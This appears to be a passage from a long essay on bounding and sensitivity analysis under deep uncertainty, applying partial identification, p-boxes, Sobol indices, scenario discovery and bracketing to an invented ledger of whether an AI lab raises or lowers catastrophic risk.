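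The last range is about a ninth as wide as the first, but it still includes zero. The sign of the effect depends on the underlying trend, which is how much the murder rate would have changed if the law had stayed the same. Under the second row's assumptions, someone who thinks the rate would have fallen by 3 or more has to conclude that the death penalty increases murder, and someone who thinks it would have risen by 8 or more has to conclude that it deters murder. People who disagree about the death penalty can therefore look for evidence about the trend instead of arguing about the total.

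The same problem arises in measuring how much a lab hurries its rivals. Suppose rivals cut their safety testing by two months after a lab's launch. If growing demand would have led them to cut it by zero to three months anyway, the lab's effect is somewhere between two months of testing lost and one month gained. Records from several launches and several rivals could narrow this range, but the estimate would still depend on an assumption about the trend.

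### A ledger for an invented lab

Few of the inputs to a lab's net effect are measured as well as murder rates. One can still do the calculation by giving each input a range. The lab and all the numbers in this example are invented, and the numbers are not estimates for Anthropic or any other company.

The lab affects the risk through three channels. Competition costs the world *t* months of preparation for powerful AI, and each lost month adds *c* points to the probability of catastrophe. The lab's safety methods would lower the risk by *s* points if every rival used them, and the share that does is *a*. Its influence on policy adds *p* points, which may be negative. So

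net effect = *t* × *c* − *a* × *s* + *p*.

| Channel | Ranges of the inputs | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | *t* from 0 to 6 months, *c* from 0.05 to 0.2 points a month | 0 to +1.2 |
| Shared safety methods | *a* from 0.1 to 0.6, *s* from 0.5 to 2 points | −1.2 to −0.05 |
| Policy | *p* from −0.5 to +0.3 points | −0.5 to +0.3 |
| Total | | −1.7 to +1.45 |

In the best case, rivals don't hurry at all, 60 per cent of them adopt methods that work very well, and the lab's lobbying helps. In the worst case, the world loses six months that matter a lot, hardly any rivals adopt the methods, the methods barely work, and the lobbying backfires. The lab could therefore either reduce or increase catastrophic risk overall.

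Nothing in the calculation makes values near the middle of this range more likely than values near its ends, so the midpoint, about −0.1, isn't an estimate. The range also isn't a confidence interval, which would express the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample. Manski and Pepper give the same warning about their own ranges.

The range excludes an increase of 5 points in risk, so anyone who thinks this lab adds that much must reject one of the inputs or name a channel the calculation leaves out. The argument can then be about that input or channel.

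Sources often disagree about a single input. Suppose the lab's staff put adoption at between 0.4 and 0.6, while its critics say 0.1 to 0.3. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one group is wrong. A cautious analyst who can't tell which should use 0.1 to 0.6. If the ranges did overlap, and there was good reason to think both were right, the analyst could use only the part they share. In one of Manski's examples, data on three doctors' patients give ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1 for the probability of survival. If the probability is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5, the lower limit of the third range, and 0.6, the upper limit of the second.

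Averaging the sources is riskier, because it can hide their disagreement. Manski writes that climate scientists often combine forecasts from several dozen groups into one, although nobody has established which model is best. He would keep all the credible forecasts and choose a policy knowing that any of them might be right.

### When the inputs are connected

Now suppose better evidence narrows two of the ledger's ranges, showing that the world loses at most two months and that at least 30 per cent of rivals adopt the safety methods. If we leave policy out for now, the total ranges from 0 − 0.6 × 2 = −1.2 in the best case to 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.25 in the worst. The lab now looks more likely to be helpful, but it could still be harmful.

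The worst case combines a high cost for each lost month (*c* = 0.2) with safety methods that barely work (*s* = 0.5). That combination may be impossible. If preparation time is valuable mainly because developers use it to apply safety methods, a lost month can't matter much when the methods are poor. Suppose the connection is exact, with *c* = 0.1 × *s*. As *s* goes from 0.5 to 2, *c* goes from 0.05 to 0.2, so both inputs keep their full ranges. The total without policy becomes

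*t* × 0.1 × *s* − *a* × *s* = *s* × (0.1 × *t* − *a*).

The part in brackets is between −0.6 and −0.1, so the total is between −1.2 and −0.05. The lab now reduces risk in every case, though we have learned nothing new about any single input. Adding policy back makes the range −1.7 to +0.25, so the lab could again either reduce or increase risk.

*Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals* (Ferson and Kreinovich, 2006) defines dependence between two such inputs as any restriction on which of their values can occur together. In one example, a number between 0 and 1 multiplies a number between 1 and 11. If every pairing is possible, the product is between 0 and 11. If one number moves down its range in exact proportion as the other moves up, the product can't exceed 3.025, which it reaches near the middle of both ranges, at 0.55 times 5.5. Checking only the ends would give products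 of 0 and 1 and miss this maximum. For the ledger, checking the ends is enough, because changing any one input while holding the others fixed moves the total steadily in one direction.

A different connection between *c* and *s* can leave the range unchanged. Perhaps good safety methods are quick to apply, so a lost month matters less when the methods work better. If *c* falls steadily from 0.2 to 0.05 as *s* rises from 0.5 to 2, the worst case is possible again and the range without policy returns to −1.2 to +0.25. Both assumptions about lost months are plausible, and the sign of the net effect depends on which is true.

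The result also depends on how tightly the two inputs are connected. If a lost month can add any amount of risk up to 0.2 × *s*, with the same ceiling of 0.2 points, the worst case is +0.1. An analyst who claims a negative sign must therefore defend something close to the exact formula, and showing that the two inputs generally rise together would not be enough.

Other inputs may be connected too. For example, rivals that watch a lab closely might both hurry more and copy more. If adoption rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 as the time lost rises from zero to two months, and *c* and *s* are unconnected, the range without policy is −1.1 to +0.1. This connection removes most of the worst case.

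When analysts know nothing about how the inputs are connected, Ferson and Kreinovich advise them to allow every pairing of input values. That can make the resulting range too wide, but it will contain the true value if the individual ranges are right.

### Adding what is known about probabilities

Allowing every pairing is very different from assuming that the inputs are statistically independent, because independence makes extreme combinations rare. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the world loses more than four months and a 40 per cent chance that few rivals adopt the lab's methods. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. If we don't know how they are related, it could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet showed in 1935 that the chance of two events both happening can't exceed the chance of the less likely one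 and must be at least the sum of their chances minus 1, or zero if that is negative.

In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004), Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues call it a myth that risk analysts can safely ignore such connections. In engineering, a single cause such as a flood or a fire can disable several components at once, and these shared failures can matter more than separate faults. A lab's channels might also share a cause. For example, fierce competition for customers would make rivals hurry and leave them less patient with someone else's safety methods.

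Probability bounds analysis uses partial knowledge of probabilities without assuming the rest. The analyst sets an upper and a lower limit on the probability that an input is at or below each value. These limits form a probability box, or p-box, and any distribution that fits between them is allowed. Suppose the evidence supports only the claims that *t* is between 0 and 6 months and that its median is 2 months. Then the chance that the world loses one month or less could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, and the chance that it loses four months or less could be anything from 50 to 100 per cent.

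We again leave policy out and assume that we know the other inputs exactly. Each lost month adds 0.2 points of risk, and the safety methods remove 0.6. If the world loses *t* months, the net effect is 0.2 × *t* − 0.6, which is negative when *t* is less than 3. Because the median of *t* is 2, there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the lab reduces risk. But the average of *t* could be as low as 1 or as high as 4, depending on how the probability is spread on each side of the median. The expected effect is therefore between −0.4 and +0.2 points, so we still can't tell whether the lab raises or lowers risk on average.

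Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, tested how much dependence between inputs matters in a model of livestock imports. An inspector decides how many animals to test for disease before admitting a herd. The infection rate and the cost of an outbreak have p-boxes, and the two measures of the test's accuracy have ordinary distributions. When the infection rate and outbreak cost were independent of the test's accuracy, the chance of an expected loss above 3 million was between 0 and 47.5 per cent. When the dependence was unknown, the upper limit rose to 52.5 per cent. A standard analysis with one distribution for each input gave a median loss of about 1.4 million, while the p-boxes allowed a median from 0.3 to 3.1 million.

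In this example, the vagueness of the inputs mattered much more than the connections between them. In the ledger, however, one connection was enough to settle the sign of the total without policy. Iskandar concludes that an analyst must defend the assumption of independence rather than adopt it by default.

### How bounds go wrong

The bounds can be wrong if the ranges behind them are wrong, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose each of the ledger's five ranges has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If we don't know how the errors are related, the chance could be as low as 50 per cent. The total might still fall within the bounds when one input falls outside its range, because errors can offset each other.

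A modest error can change the verdict. In the version of the ledger where the result is clearly negative, the world lost at most two months. If the true limit is four, the range runs from −1.2 to +0.2 and the sign is uncertain again. Making every range a little wider may not fix this, because biased evidence can make the result misleading however cautious the bounds are, as Iskandar points out. Bias is a concern when judging AI labs because much of what outsiders know about the spread of safety practices comes from the companies themselves.

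Cautious analysts may have the opposite problem of producing ranges too wide to use. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a worst-case approach to surveys in which some people don't answer. Cochran later played it down because the possible errors it gave were too large to be useful. Manski and others who work on partial identification think a wide range is worth reporting, because it shows that nobody can draw a stronger conclusion from the available data and credible assumptions. That is a good reason not to give a falsely precise estimate, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to join a lab who learns only that the lab's effect is between −1.7 and +1.45 points.

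People who want a clear answer may also choose assumptions to reach a conclusion they have already decided on. Manski calls this "conflating science and advocacy" and lists it among the bad habits of policy research. The ledger makes it easy to do. Suppose a defender and a critic of the lab both leave out policy. The defender can assume that the world loses at most two months, that at least 30 per cent of rivals adopt the lab's methods, and that *c* = 0.1 × *s*. The result then ranges from −1.2 to −0.05. The critic can assume that the world loses at least three months, that each month adds at least 0.15 points, and that at most 20 per cent of rivals adopt the methods. The result then ranges from +0.05 to +1.15. Both use only values within the original ranges, and both can truthfully claim to have considered best and worst cases.

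Readers can ask to see the widest range first, and then the reason for each step that narrowed it. It also helps if the analyst chose the ranges before calculating the total. These precautions make an unexplained step easy to notice, though they don't make a weak assumption true.

The most serious failure is to leave out a channel, because the bounds then don't allow for it. In some fields, a known total limits the resulting error. In *A strategy for bounding attributable risk*, Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004) sought an upper limit on lung cancer deaths from poorly understood causes. They used the fact that deaths from all causes can't add up to more than the number of people who died. For example, if 100 people died and well-understood causes killed at least 80 of them, everything else killed at most 20. In *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, Greenland (2004)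 called the approach "logically incomplete" and thought it invited serious misuse. In *Response to Sander Greenland's critique of bounding analysis*, Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan (2004) maintained that bounding is not an alternative to standard risk assessment and that asking experts is no substitute for doing the science.

Even this disputed method can't be used for an AI lab, because nobody can observe a lab's net effect the way cancer researchers can count deaths. Without that total, researchers can't subtract the effects of the known channels to find how much the others contribute.

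The invented ledger has a large omission of this kind. It covers the lab's influence on rivals and governments but not the chance that the lab's own models cause a catastrophe. If that channel adds between 0 and 0.5 points of risk, the range that was entirely negative, −1.2 to −0.05, becomes −1.2 to +0.45. One could also add a line for channels nobody has thought of, much as DiGiovanni included "anything else" among the outcomes in his model. But nobody knows how wide its range should be, and if it could add more than 0.05 points, the sign would be uncertain even before counting policy or the lab's own models.

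## Finding which assumptions decide the sign

If the range for a lab's net effect includes zero, the next step is to find which inputs could change its sign. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a result changes when its inputs change. Its four common methods range from the simplest, which takes a few minutes with a calculator, to one that can take thousands of runs of a computer model.

The invented ledger is small enough to try all of them. Its formula was

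net effect = *t* × *c* − *a* × *s* + *p*,

where *t* is the months lost to competition, *c* the risk each month adds, *a* the share of rivals that adopt the lab's safety methods, *s* the strength of those methods and *p* the effect of its influence on policy. A convenient place to start is the middle of each range: *t* = 3, *c* = 0.125, *a* = 0.35, *s* = 1.25 and *p* = −0.1. The total is then

3 × 0.125 − 0.35 × 1.25 − 0.1 = −0.16 points,

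so the lab appears to reduce risk slightly.

### One input at a time

The easiest method is to move one input from the bottom of its range to the top while the others stay at their midpoints. The difference between the two totals is that input's swing. Analysts often plot the swings in a tornado diagram, a set of horizontal bars with the longest at the top.

A switching value is the value of one input at which the sign of the total changes while the other inputs stay fixed. Setting the total to zero and solving for that input gives its switching value. With every other input at its midpoint, the total is zero when 0.125 × *t* = 0.5375, where *t* is the number of months lost, so the switching value of *t* is 4.3 months.

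| Input | Range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end | Swing | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (*p*) | −0.5 to +0.3 | −0.56 | +0.24 | 0.8 | +0.06 |
| Months lost (*t*) | 0 to 6 | −0.54 | +0.21 | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| Adoption (*a*) | 0.1 to 0.6 | +0.15 | −0.48 | 0.625 | 0.22 |
| Strength of methods (*s*) | 0.5 to 2 | +0.10 | −0.43 | 0.525 | 0.79 |
| Cost of a month (*c*) | 0.05 to 0.2 | −0.39 | +0.06 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

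Every switching value lies inside its input's range, so changing any one of the five inputs alone can reverse the verdict. Policy needs to move about 40 per cent of the way from its midpoint to its harmful end, and even the cost of a month needs to move only about 70 per cent of the way.

However, learning the exact value of any one of the five inputs would not settle the sign of the total, because the ranges of the other four would still allow either sign. For example, even if somebody proved that the lab doesn't shorten the world's preparation time at all, the total could still be as high as +0.25, because rivals might ignore the safety methods and the lobbying might backfire.

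Switching values are routine in government. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, tells officials to calculate them at least for the option they prefer. The Treasury's companion guide, *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), uses an imaginary project called Willow, with a set-up cost of £2,000,000 and a net value to society of £582,000. If its equipment costs 20 per cent more than expected every year, the net value falls to £507,000, and if it costs 40 per cent more, to £432,000. At that rate, equipment would have to cost about two and a half times the forecast before Willow stopped being worthwhile. A much smaller percentage rise in the set-up cost would have the same effect, since its switching value is £2,582,000, only 29 per cent above the forecast.

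Whether 29 per cent is a comfortable margin depends on how wrong such forecasts usually are. HM Treasury adds up to 66 per cent to the expected capital cost of an unusual civil engineering project, because planners tend to be too optimistic. If Willow were a project of that kind, an ordinary overrun would exceed its margin.

A switching value can also make an argument more specific. A defender who thinks, as Karnofsky does of Anthropic, that the lab barely hurries its rivals would put *t* near zero. A critic who accepts the other midpoints then has to argue that the world loses more than 4.3 months. Testing records could help them estimate that loss, though they may still disagree.

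### Inputs that move together

Moving inputs one at a time makes a verdict look more robust than it is. In the table, the total stays between −0.56 and +0.24, although the ledger's full range is −1.7 to +1.45. If all five inputs move towards their harmful ends together, the sign reverses about a tenth of the way there, a change too small to notice in estimates this rough. For example, the total is just above zero at *t* = 3.3, *c* = 0.133, *a* = 0.32, *s* = 1.17 and *p* = −0.06.

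In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni use geometry to show how much an analyst misses by changing one input at a time. If each input is rescaled to run from −1 to +1, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square. Someone who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time never gets further than 1 from it, so every combination they try lies within the circle that just fits in the square. That circle covers 79 per cent of the square, but the share shrinks quickly as inputs are added. With five inputs, the equivalent of the circle covers about 16 per cent of the possible combinations. With ten, as Saltelli (2016) points out, 99.75 per cent of them remain unexplored.

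The ranking can also mislead, because it depends on how much harm we assume each lost month does. The swing of *t*, the number of months lost, is 0.75 if each month does 0.125 points of harm. At 0.2 points, the swing is 1.2 and *t* is easily the most important input. At 0.05 points, the swing is 0.3 and *t* is the least important of the five.

A result in Borgonovo and Rabitti's *Screening* gives a check for such interactions that takes fairly little computation. The analyst measures an input's effect twice, once from the base case and once from the case in which all the inputs have changed. Raising *t* from 3 to 6 months adds 0.375 points when the other inputs are at their midpoints, but 0.6 points when they are all at their harmful ends. The difference of 0.225 means that the effect of lost time depends on another input, which is how many points each lost month adds.

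Many published analyses skip such checks. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a review led by Saltelli, covered 18 papers in economics and finance. Eight used a method that varies one input at a time, and five used one that varies all the inputs together. At least 16 of the 18 models were nonlinear, and the choice of method is most likely to matter for such models.

### Sobol indices

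The best-known method that varies all the inputs together comes from the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. It measures how much of the variance in the total, meaning the average squared distance of the total from its mean, comes from each input. Unlike the first two methods, it needs a probability distribution for every input.

*Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) gives the first-order index of an input *X* as

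*S* = V[E(*Y* | *X*)] ÷ V(*Y*),

where *Y* is the model's result, V means variance and E means average. To calculate it, fix *X* at some value and average the result over everything the other inputs might do. Then repeat this for other values of *X* and see how much the average varies. Dividing by the total variance turns the answer into a share. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) offers a more intuitive reading: the index is the share of the variance that you could expect to get rid of by learning the true value of *X*.

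An input may also matter because of how it combines with others. The total-order index includes those interactions:

*T* = E[V(*Y* | every input except *X*)] ÷ V(*Y*).

This time the analyst fixes all the other inputs and measures how much variance *X* can still cause, then averages over the values the others might take. If the inputs are independent, the difference between the two indices is the part that *X* contributes through interactions. An input with a total-order index close to zero hardly affects the spread of the result, whatever values the other inputs take.

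If every value in an input's range in the ledger is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the variance of the total is about 0.182. For a given value of *p*, the policy input, the average total is *p* − 0.0625, so this average has the same variance as *p*. The variance of a quantity spread evenly over a range is the width squared divided by 12, which for policy is 0.8² ÷ 12, or 0.053. Policy therefore accounts for 29 per cent of the total's variance.

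| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 29% | 29% |
| Months lost | 26% | 29% |
| Adoption | 18% | 20% |
| Strength of methods | 13% | 15% |
| Cost of a month | 9% | 12% |

The first-order indices rank the inputs in the same order as the tornado diagram and add up to about 95 per cent, so interactions account for only the remaining 5. For this ledger the extra work was hardly worth it. It would be worth it for a model with more interactions, but such a model usually needs a computer. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), the standard design takes *N* × (*k* + 2) runs for *k* inputs, where *N* is the size of the basic sample. With a sample of 1,000, even five inputs take 7,000 runs.

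The indices also measure how much each input contributes to the spread of the total, which may not affect its sign. If a lab's net effect were certain to be between −3 and −1 points, one input might account for all of the variance, but the lab would lower risk whatever that input's value. In the ledger, the sign is uncertain, but learning the exact effect of policy would usually leave it about as doubtful as before, because the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) would fall only from 0.43 points to 0.36 and the average total is only −0.16.

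### Searching for the cases that go wrong

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method that deals with the sign more directly and doesn't start from probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. The researchers start with a plan, rather than predicting the future and then choosing one. They model the plan under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions, then look for the assumptions shared by the runs in which it fails.

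This last step is called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes a scenario here as a set of future conditions under which a proposed policy misses its goals. Statistical algorithms search the runs for a few simple conditions that identify most of the failures.

One of RAND's applications was a dispute about the sign of an effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress passed a law in 2002 under which the government would help insurers pay for very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of every size. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, one of the main questions was whether it saved or cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that it would cost taxpayers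 money.

RAND built a model with 17 uncertain inputs and ran it for thousands of combinations of their values. Whether the law saved money depended most on two inputs: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses (about twice the losses of 2001), and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners. The second input matters because taxpayers may end up paying for uninsured buildings even without the law, and the law was meant to reduce the number of those buildings.

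The two agencies had no way to represent uncertainty about future Congresses, so they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues found that almost any other assumption would have given the opposite answer, and that the law saved money over a wide range of plausible assumptions. Congress renewed the law. The researchers credit their analysis with a significant part in the debate, though they are describing their own institute's work, and Congress might well have renewed the law without it. The analysis replaced a question about 17 uncertain quantities with one that any member of Congress could judge, namely whether Congress would really give nothing to the victims of a huge attack.

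In another of their examples, a water agency in southern California had a long-term plan that ignored climate change. Its costs were at least 20 per cent higher than expected in 120 of 200 model runs. Six inputs were uncertain, and the overruns came from a combination of three: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain reaching the underground reserves fell by at least 3 per cent, and the climate affected imported water more than expected. Any one of these alone did little damage, so someone varying one input at a time could easily have concluded that the plan was safe.

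A small version of the search works for the ledger. Each input takes one of two values, either halfway from its midpoint to the bottom of its range or halfway from its midpoint to the top. The lab raises risk in 12 of the 32 combinations.

| | Policy adds 0.1 points | Policy removes 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| World loses 4.5 months | Raises risk in 7 of 8 | Raises risk in 3 of 8 |
| World loses 1.5 months | Raises risk in 2 of 8 | Raises risk in 0 of 8 |

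If competition takes away a lot of time and the lobbying backfires, the lab raises risk in every combination but one, where a lost month adds little risk and many rivals adopt methods that work well. If competition takes away little time and the lobbying helps, the lab lowers risk in every combination. So on these numbers the verdict depends mostly on two of the five inputs, and a person who is confident about both can reach one without knowing much about the rest.

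The lab raises risk in 12 of the 32 combinations of assumptions, but that doesn't mean it has a 37.5 per cent chance of raising risk, because the combinations need not be equally likely.

### How large a missing effect would have to be

All these methods vary inputs already in the model. A simpler calculation shows how large an omitted effect would have to be to reverse the sign. At the midpoints the total is −0.16 points, so an omitted effect that raises risk by more than 0.16 points would reverse it. HM Treasury recommends a similar step for benefits that officials cannot express in money. They work out how much such a benefit would have to be worth for the project to break even, then explain whether past evidence makes that value likely.

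Epidemiologists do something comparable for hidden confounders. Suppose a disease is twice as common among coffee drinkers as among other people. Coffee might cause it, or coffee drinkers might simply smoke more, in which case smoking is a confounder. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure called the E-value, which is the smallest strength a hidden confounder would need in order to explain away the whole association. If the risk is *R* times as high in the exposed group,

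E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1)).

For *R* = 2 this is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Smoking would have to be 3.4 times as common among coffee drinkers and multiply the risk of the disease by 3.4. If one of those links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The E-value involves two links because a confounder has to be connected with both the coffee and the disease. An effect left out of the ledger adds directly to the total, so only its size has to be specified.

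With both calculations, the reader still has to decide whether something that large is plausible. Epidemiologists are better able to judge this because they can compare 3.4 with the strength of confounders that other studies have measured. Someone assessing an AI lab can only make comparisons with other channels whose size is also uncertain.

Even so, 0.16 points is a small margin. The ledger leaves out the risk from the lab's own models, which might add 0.5 points, and a third of that would make the lab harmful. So would four smaller omissions that each add 0.05 points. The sign of a −2 point total would be much more secure, because reversing it would take more than 2 points of omitted risk, and the worst case for competition was only 1.2. DiGiovanni would presumably object that nobody can say how likely an unknown effect of either size is. That is a fair objection to calling the larger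 total proven, but it doesn't make the two totals equally doubtful.

### Which inputs to study

Lewis, who defends best guesses by pointing to forecasters, also has an argument about where to direct further research. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* argues that complex cluelessness doesn't require credal sets. A person can give a single best guess and add that it is fragile, meaning that more time on the question would probably change it. A guess is resilient if more thought wouldn't change it.

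On this account, simple cluelessness is a case of resilient uncertainty. Clicking a button a second later might cause a hurricane or prevent one, but no amount of study would reveal which, so there is no point in trying to find out. With complex cluelessness, the guesses are fragile and there is a reasonable prospect of improving them. In Lewis's example of the malaria charity, the effect of population size on technological progress is harder to estimate than the number of deaths that bednets prevent, but he thinks it matters so much more to the total that it is the better thing to study. He considers it a serious mistake to study the easy inputs carefully and guess casually at the important ones.

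The best input to study is one that strongly affects the total and has a range that research can narrow. The ledger ranks inputs only by their effect on the total. Policy has the largest swing, but suppose a year's research would narrow its range by only a tenth, which would cut its swing by 0.08 points. Records of how long rivals tested their models before and after the lab's launches might halve the range for months lost, which would cut its swing by 0.375 points. Surveying which safety methods rivals have adopted might halve the range for adoption and cut its swing by about 0.31 points. Either would be a better use of the year than studying policy.

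Lewis is confident that guesses can improve partly because of his own forecasts of political events. He scored about 0.23 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, and the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. Both results are comfortably better than answering "50 per cent" to everything, which scores 0.5 on the version of the scale Lewis uses. He reports a score of 0.02 for giving a 10 per cent chance to something that didn't happen, which is twice 0.1². One reader objected that the median forecaster did worse than always answering "50 per cent", but seems to have used a different version, on which that strategy scores 0.25. However, these questions had answers within a year or so, unlike the question of a lab's net effect.

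One good reply to Lewis is that uncertainty can be both complex and resilient. Another commenter gave the example of which beings are conscious, where there are specific reasons on each side and even millions of years of research might leave much doubt. Resilience explains why further study isn't worth the effort, but it doesn't make the effects cancel out as they do in simple cases. Lewis himself expects that thinking more about whether economic growth is good for the long-term future would change his central estimate but reduce his uncertainty only a little.

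Some of a lab's inputs may be like this. The effect of its lobbying depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and informed estimates of that still differ by a factor of 500. Research could even widen a range, for instance by revealing an unforeseen way for a policy to backfire. Lewis advises acting on the best guess in such cases. That may be sensible for someone who has to choose, but the guess still isn't evidence about the sign.

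### Wrong ranges and wrong models

The results of a sensitivity analysis can depend heavily on the ranges the analyst chooses. Policy ranks first in the ledger because its range is 0.8 points wide. If the analyst had used −0.3 to +0.1, the swing would have been 0.4 points and policy would have ranked last. An input can therefore look important because it matters, or because the analyst was more candid about its uncertainty than about that of the other inputs. Critics who think a range is too narrow can redo the calculation with their own, which takes little time for the first two methods.

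A mistake in the model itself is harder to catch, because every run repeats it. The ledger treats the cost of a lost month and the strength of the safety methods as unrelated. Suppose they are connected by *c* = 0.1 × *s*, as they might be if time were useful only for applying those methods. At the midpoints the total is still −0.16, since 0.1 × 1.25 is 0.125. But with the other inputs at their midpoints, the total now stays between −0.13 and −0.20 for every value of *s* in its range. The swing of *s* falls from 0.525 points to 0.075, so *s* can no longer change the sign of the total. Running the original model another ten thousand times would not have revealed this, because finding the connection requires thinking about why preparation time is useful.

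## Judging only the effects that can be foreseen

Sensitivity analysis may show that the verdict on a lab depends on an effect that research is unlikely to determine. One response is to leave that effect out and judge the lab by its other effects. People already do this with the remote effects of ordinary acts, and philosophers have tried to explain when it is reasonable.

Lenman thought that moral guidance need not rest on total consequences. We can condemn Richard's raid on the village and approve of his sparing Angie without knowing what followed two thousand years later. Lenman granted that unforeseeable consequences may matter enormously, as may those of an earthquake, but he thought we can't judge from either whether somebody acted well. One could similarly judge an AI lab by whether its staff are honest, keep their promises and take reasonable care. But this would assess only their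 conduct, and a lab full of scrupulous people could still raise the probability of catastrophe. To assess the lab's effect on risk, we need a way to set some consequences aside and still add up the others.

### A shorter horizon or a narrower target

The simplest way to judge only the foreseeable effects is to ask a narrower question, such as how a lab affects the risk over the next 20 years. In the October 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky accepted odds of about 60/40 that safety work with modest goals helps rather than harms, but only slightly better than even odds for the very long run. Wiblin had suggested the 60/40 figure, and he applied it only to cases in which the work makes a difference, because he thought it overwhelmingly likely that most of it wouldn't.

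Karnofsky expected the long-run odds to move closer to 50/50 as people discovered more considerations. He would also give near-even odds for malaria nets if one judged them by their effects on all future generations. He suggested that people who want a small but dependable benefit should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animal welfare instead of AI.

Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and Wiblin put the family's stake in the company at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate and said that people shouldn't simply trust him. It isn't obvious how the money would bias this particular opinion. Giving near-even odds that your employer's work does good is a modest claim, but it also makes it harder for a critic to be sure that the work does harm.

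Even if the 60/40 figure is right, it describes individual projects rather than a whole lab. The expected effect would also be zero if the possible harm were one and a half times as large as the possible benefit.

A shorter time horizon can also reverse the verdict. If a lab raises the risk of a catastrophe by 2035 but lowers the risk of one by 2100, someone who looks only as far as 2035 will conclude that the lab raises risk. There may be a good reason to stop at 2035, but if the later benefit is as well supported as the earlier harm, the reason can't be that later effects are unforeseeable.

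We can be more clueless about an early effect than about a later one, as Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. For example, we know that if humans die out next year, there will be none in 2100, even though we don't know how rivals will respond to a lab's next model. For this reason, some philosophers focus on near-term events with lasting results, such as extinction.

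That removes some of the uncertainty about the distant future, but not about how our actions affect the near-term event. DiGiovanni objects that we can't control our influence on such events precisely enough. Kollin and colleagues give examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich of how attempts to prevent a disaster might backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone build a biological weapon. A lab's effect on extinction risk has the same problem, because competition and shared safety methods push that risk in opposite directions within a few years.

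### Rules of thumb

Another approach accepts that long-run effects matter but doesn't try to estimate them. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) address the worries that people who don't know the long-term effects of their everyday decisions will be unable to decide anything, or that deciding properly will demand far more thought than anyone can give. Their answer relies on a distinction between procedural rationality, which concerns how someone decides, and substantive rationality, which concerns what they choose. They argue that it can be rational to decide by a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that ignores remote effects, even if those effects matter more than anything the heuristic considers.

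Karnofsky's career advice is a heuristic of this kind. When it is hard to tell where someone would have more impact, he tells them to go where they will thrive. He would send eight or nine in ten talented people who care about safety to the most responsible company they can find, and the rest to less careful companies, where a few people might make a large difference. A job-seeker can follow this advice without estimating any company's net effect, so their choice is not evidence of what that effect is.

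DiGiovanni objects that a heuristic can't show which option has better consequences unless we have reason to think it tracks those consequences. Chess players have reason to trust the rule of controlling the centre of the board because it has helped them win many games. Nobody has a comparable record for AI labs, since nobody has observed a lab's net effect on catastrophic risk.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, defends a heuristic for choosing between arguments instead of actions, which is to prefer the simple and robust ones. But both sides have a simple argument about Anthropic. One is that a company that thinks a technology could kill everyone shouldn't build it. The other is that if someone is going to build it anyway, it should be someone careful. Simplicity therefore doesn't help us choose between them. Robustness might, but an argument is robust only if its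 conclusion survives changes in the assumptions, and testing that brings us back to sensitivity analysis.

### The bracketing rule

Kollin and colleagues offer bracketing as a principled way to decide which consequences to set aside. They present it as an alternative to maximising total expected value, not as a quick way to estimate that total.

Their rule divides consequences by who receives them. A beneficiary can be a person, a short episode in a person's life, or a region of space and time in which good or bad things happen. The rule also uses a credal set. One option is better for a group of beneficiaries if its expected value for the group is at least as high under every distribution in the set and higher under at least one. Two options are equally good for the group if their expected values match under every distribution. To compare options A and B:

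1. Find every group for which the comparison is settled, meaning that A is better, B is better, or they are equally good. Each such group is a bracket-set.
2. Keep only the maximal bracket-sets, which are those that no larger bracket-set contains.
3. Rank A above B if A is at least as good for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one. Rank them equally if they are equally good for all of them. If neither A nor B comes out ahead and they aren't equal, or if there are no bracket-sets, there is no ranking.

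The paper's main example is the choice between the malaria charity and Make-A-Wish.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Ill child with a wish | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria donation | 10 | 0 | −100 if resources run out, 50 if not |
| Make-A-Wish donation | 0 | 1 | −100 if resources run out, 50 if not |

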